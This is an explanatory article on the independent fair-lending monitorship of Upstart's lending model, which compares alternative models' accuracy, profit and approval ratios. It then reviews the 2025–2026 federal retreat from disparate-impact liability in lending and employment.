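Upstart runs a US lending platform whose model uses applicants' education as well as credit history. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that this could disadvantage Black and Hispanic borrowers. The three parties appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, and the firm published its main test of alternatives in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022).

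The monitor searched for alternative models whenever a group's approval rate was both statistically significantly lower than the comparison group's and less than 90% of it. This threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The approval rate for Black applicants met both conditions, so the monitor tried many combinations of variables and training settings and focused on two of the resulting models.

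| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Lending partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Partners' annual rate of return | −0.45 points | −1.27 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |

The price depends on whose value the table reports. Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so both alternatives would have raised its direct revenue. The banks and investors that fund the loans would have expected less profit, and Upstart could still lose indirectly if they took their money elsewhere.

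The profit figures probably overstate the loss, because the monitor calculated them as if the predictions of Upstart's existing model were correct, which tends to make any other model's decisions look worse. The public report also withholds many results as commercially sensitive, including how much Model 2 improved approval ratios, so outsiders can't compare the model's published estimated cost with the fairness gained.

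The monitor based the acceptable loss on the uncertainty in the existing model's performance. Upstart had tested that model by dividing past loans into five parts, training on four and measuring the error on the fifth, with each part left out in turn. The average error had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor reasoned that an alternative within 10 points should serve the business equally well, since Upstart was willing to deploy a model that might easily turn out 10 points worse than its average. Of Models 2 and 4, only Model 2 qualified. The monitor would probably have recommended it, but Upstart updated its model before the tests were finished.

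Another test supported the view that small differences may not last. An alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same years as the training data was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five subsets. The monitor urged caution, partly because it had used some of the later data to decide which variables to remove.

Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger, but rejected the 10-point range. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records the impasse. Upstart wanted to test both models on the same loans and measure the difference, while the monitor wanted to check whether the alternative's performance fell within the existing model's range. Upstart maintains that the monitor's alternative would have made its predictions unacceptably inaccurate,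 and says it offered its own alternative, which the monitor did not validate.

Upstart's method is the better way to measure the loss because testing both models on the same loans removes the noise they share, just as comparing only the swapped people does for the standard deviation in the training programme. The monitor's range is a poor margin because it depends on how the firm runs its tests. The monitor estimated that using 15 parts instead of five would have shrunk the range from 10 points to about 5, though the business would have been just as able to bear a loss.

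But the monitor was right that a detectable loss may be too small to matter. Upstart's model was built to do well on the chosen error measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse, and a firm that insists on equal performance will rarely adopt one. The parties could have reconciled their positions by measuring the difference directly and comparing it with a margin fixed in advance. The monitor's 2022 report describes lenders that already have such a margin. If they let a model's performance on newer data drop by 5% before they rebuild it, they also accept a 5% drop from a fairer alternative.

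### The US position in 2026

Federal agencies have since withdrawn much of their support for disparate-impact claims. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to remove the concept from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In lending, the main change is to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and had included an "effects test" since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test on April 22, 2026, and its *12 CFR Part 1002* page states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision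 and enforcement.

The rule binds the bureau, but it is unclear whether courts will accept its new interpretation of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The rule also does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under that Act in 2015.

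In employment, the Justice Department concluded in a June 9, 2026 opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's approach is unconstitutional where it allows liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The department also rejected the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. In response, OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, deleted references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The guidelines were still in the federal code in June, according to an article on Mondaq. By July the commission planned to rescind them, but the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes this plan as a statement of intent, not a change in the law.

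Public programmes face a similar change. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* reports that in December 2025 the Justice Department effectively ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI, which bars discrimination in federally funded programmes.

None of this repeals Title VII (the employment statute) or state and city laws. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable for disparate impact under both, even if federal agencies enforce it less. An employer that stops comparing selection rates would also lose information it may need in other cases, because statistics on group outcomes can also be evidence of intentional discrimination.
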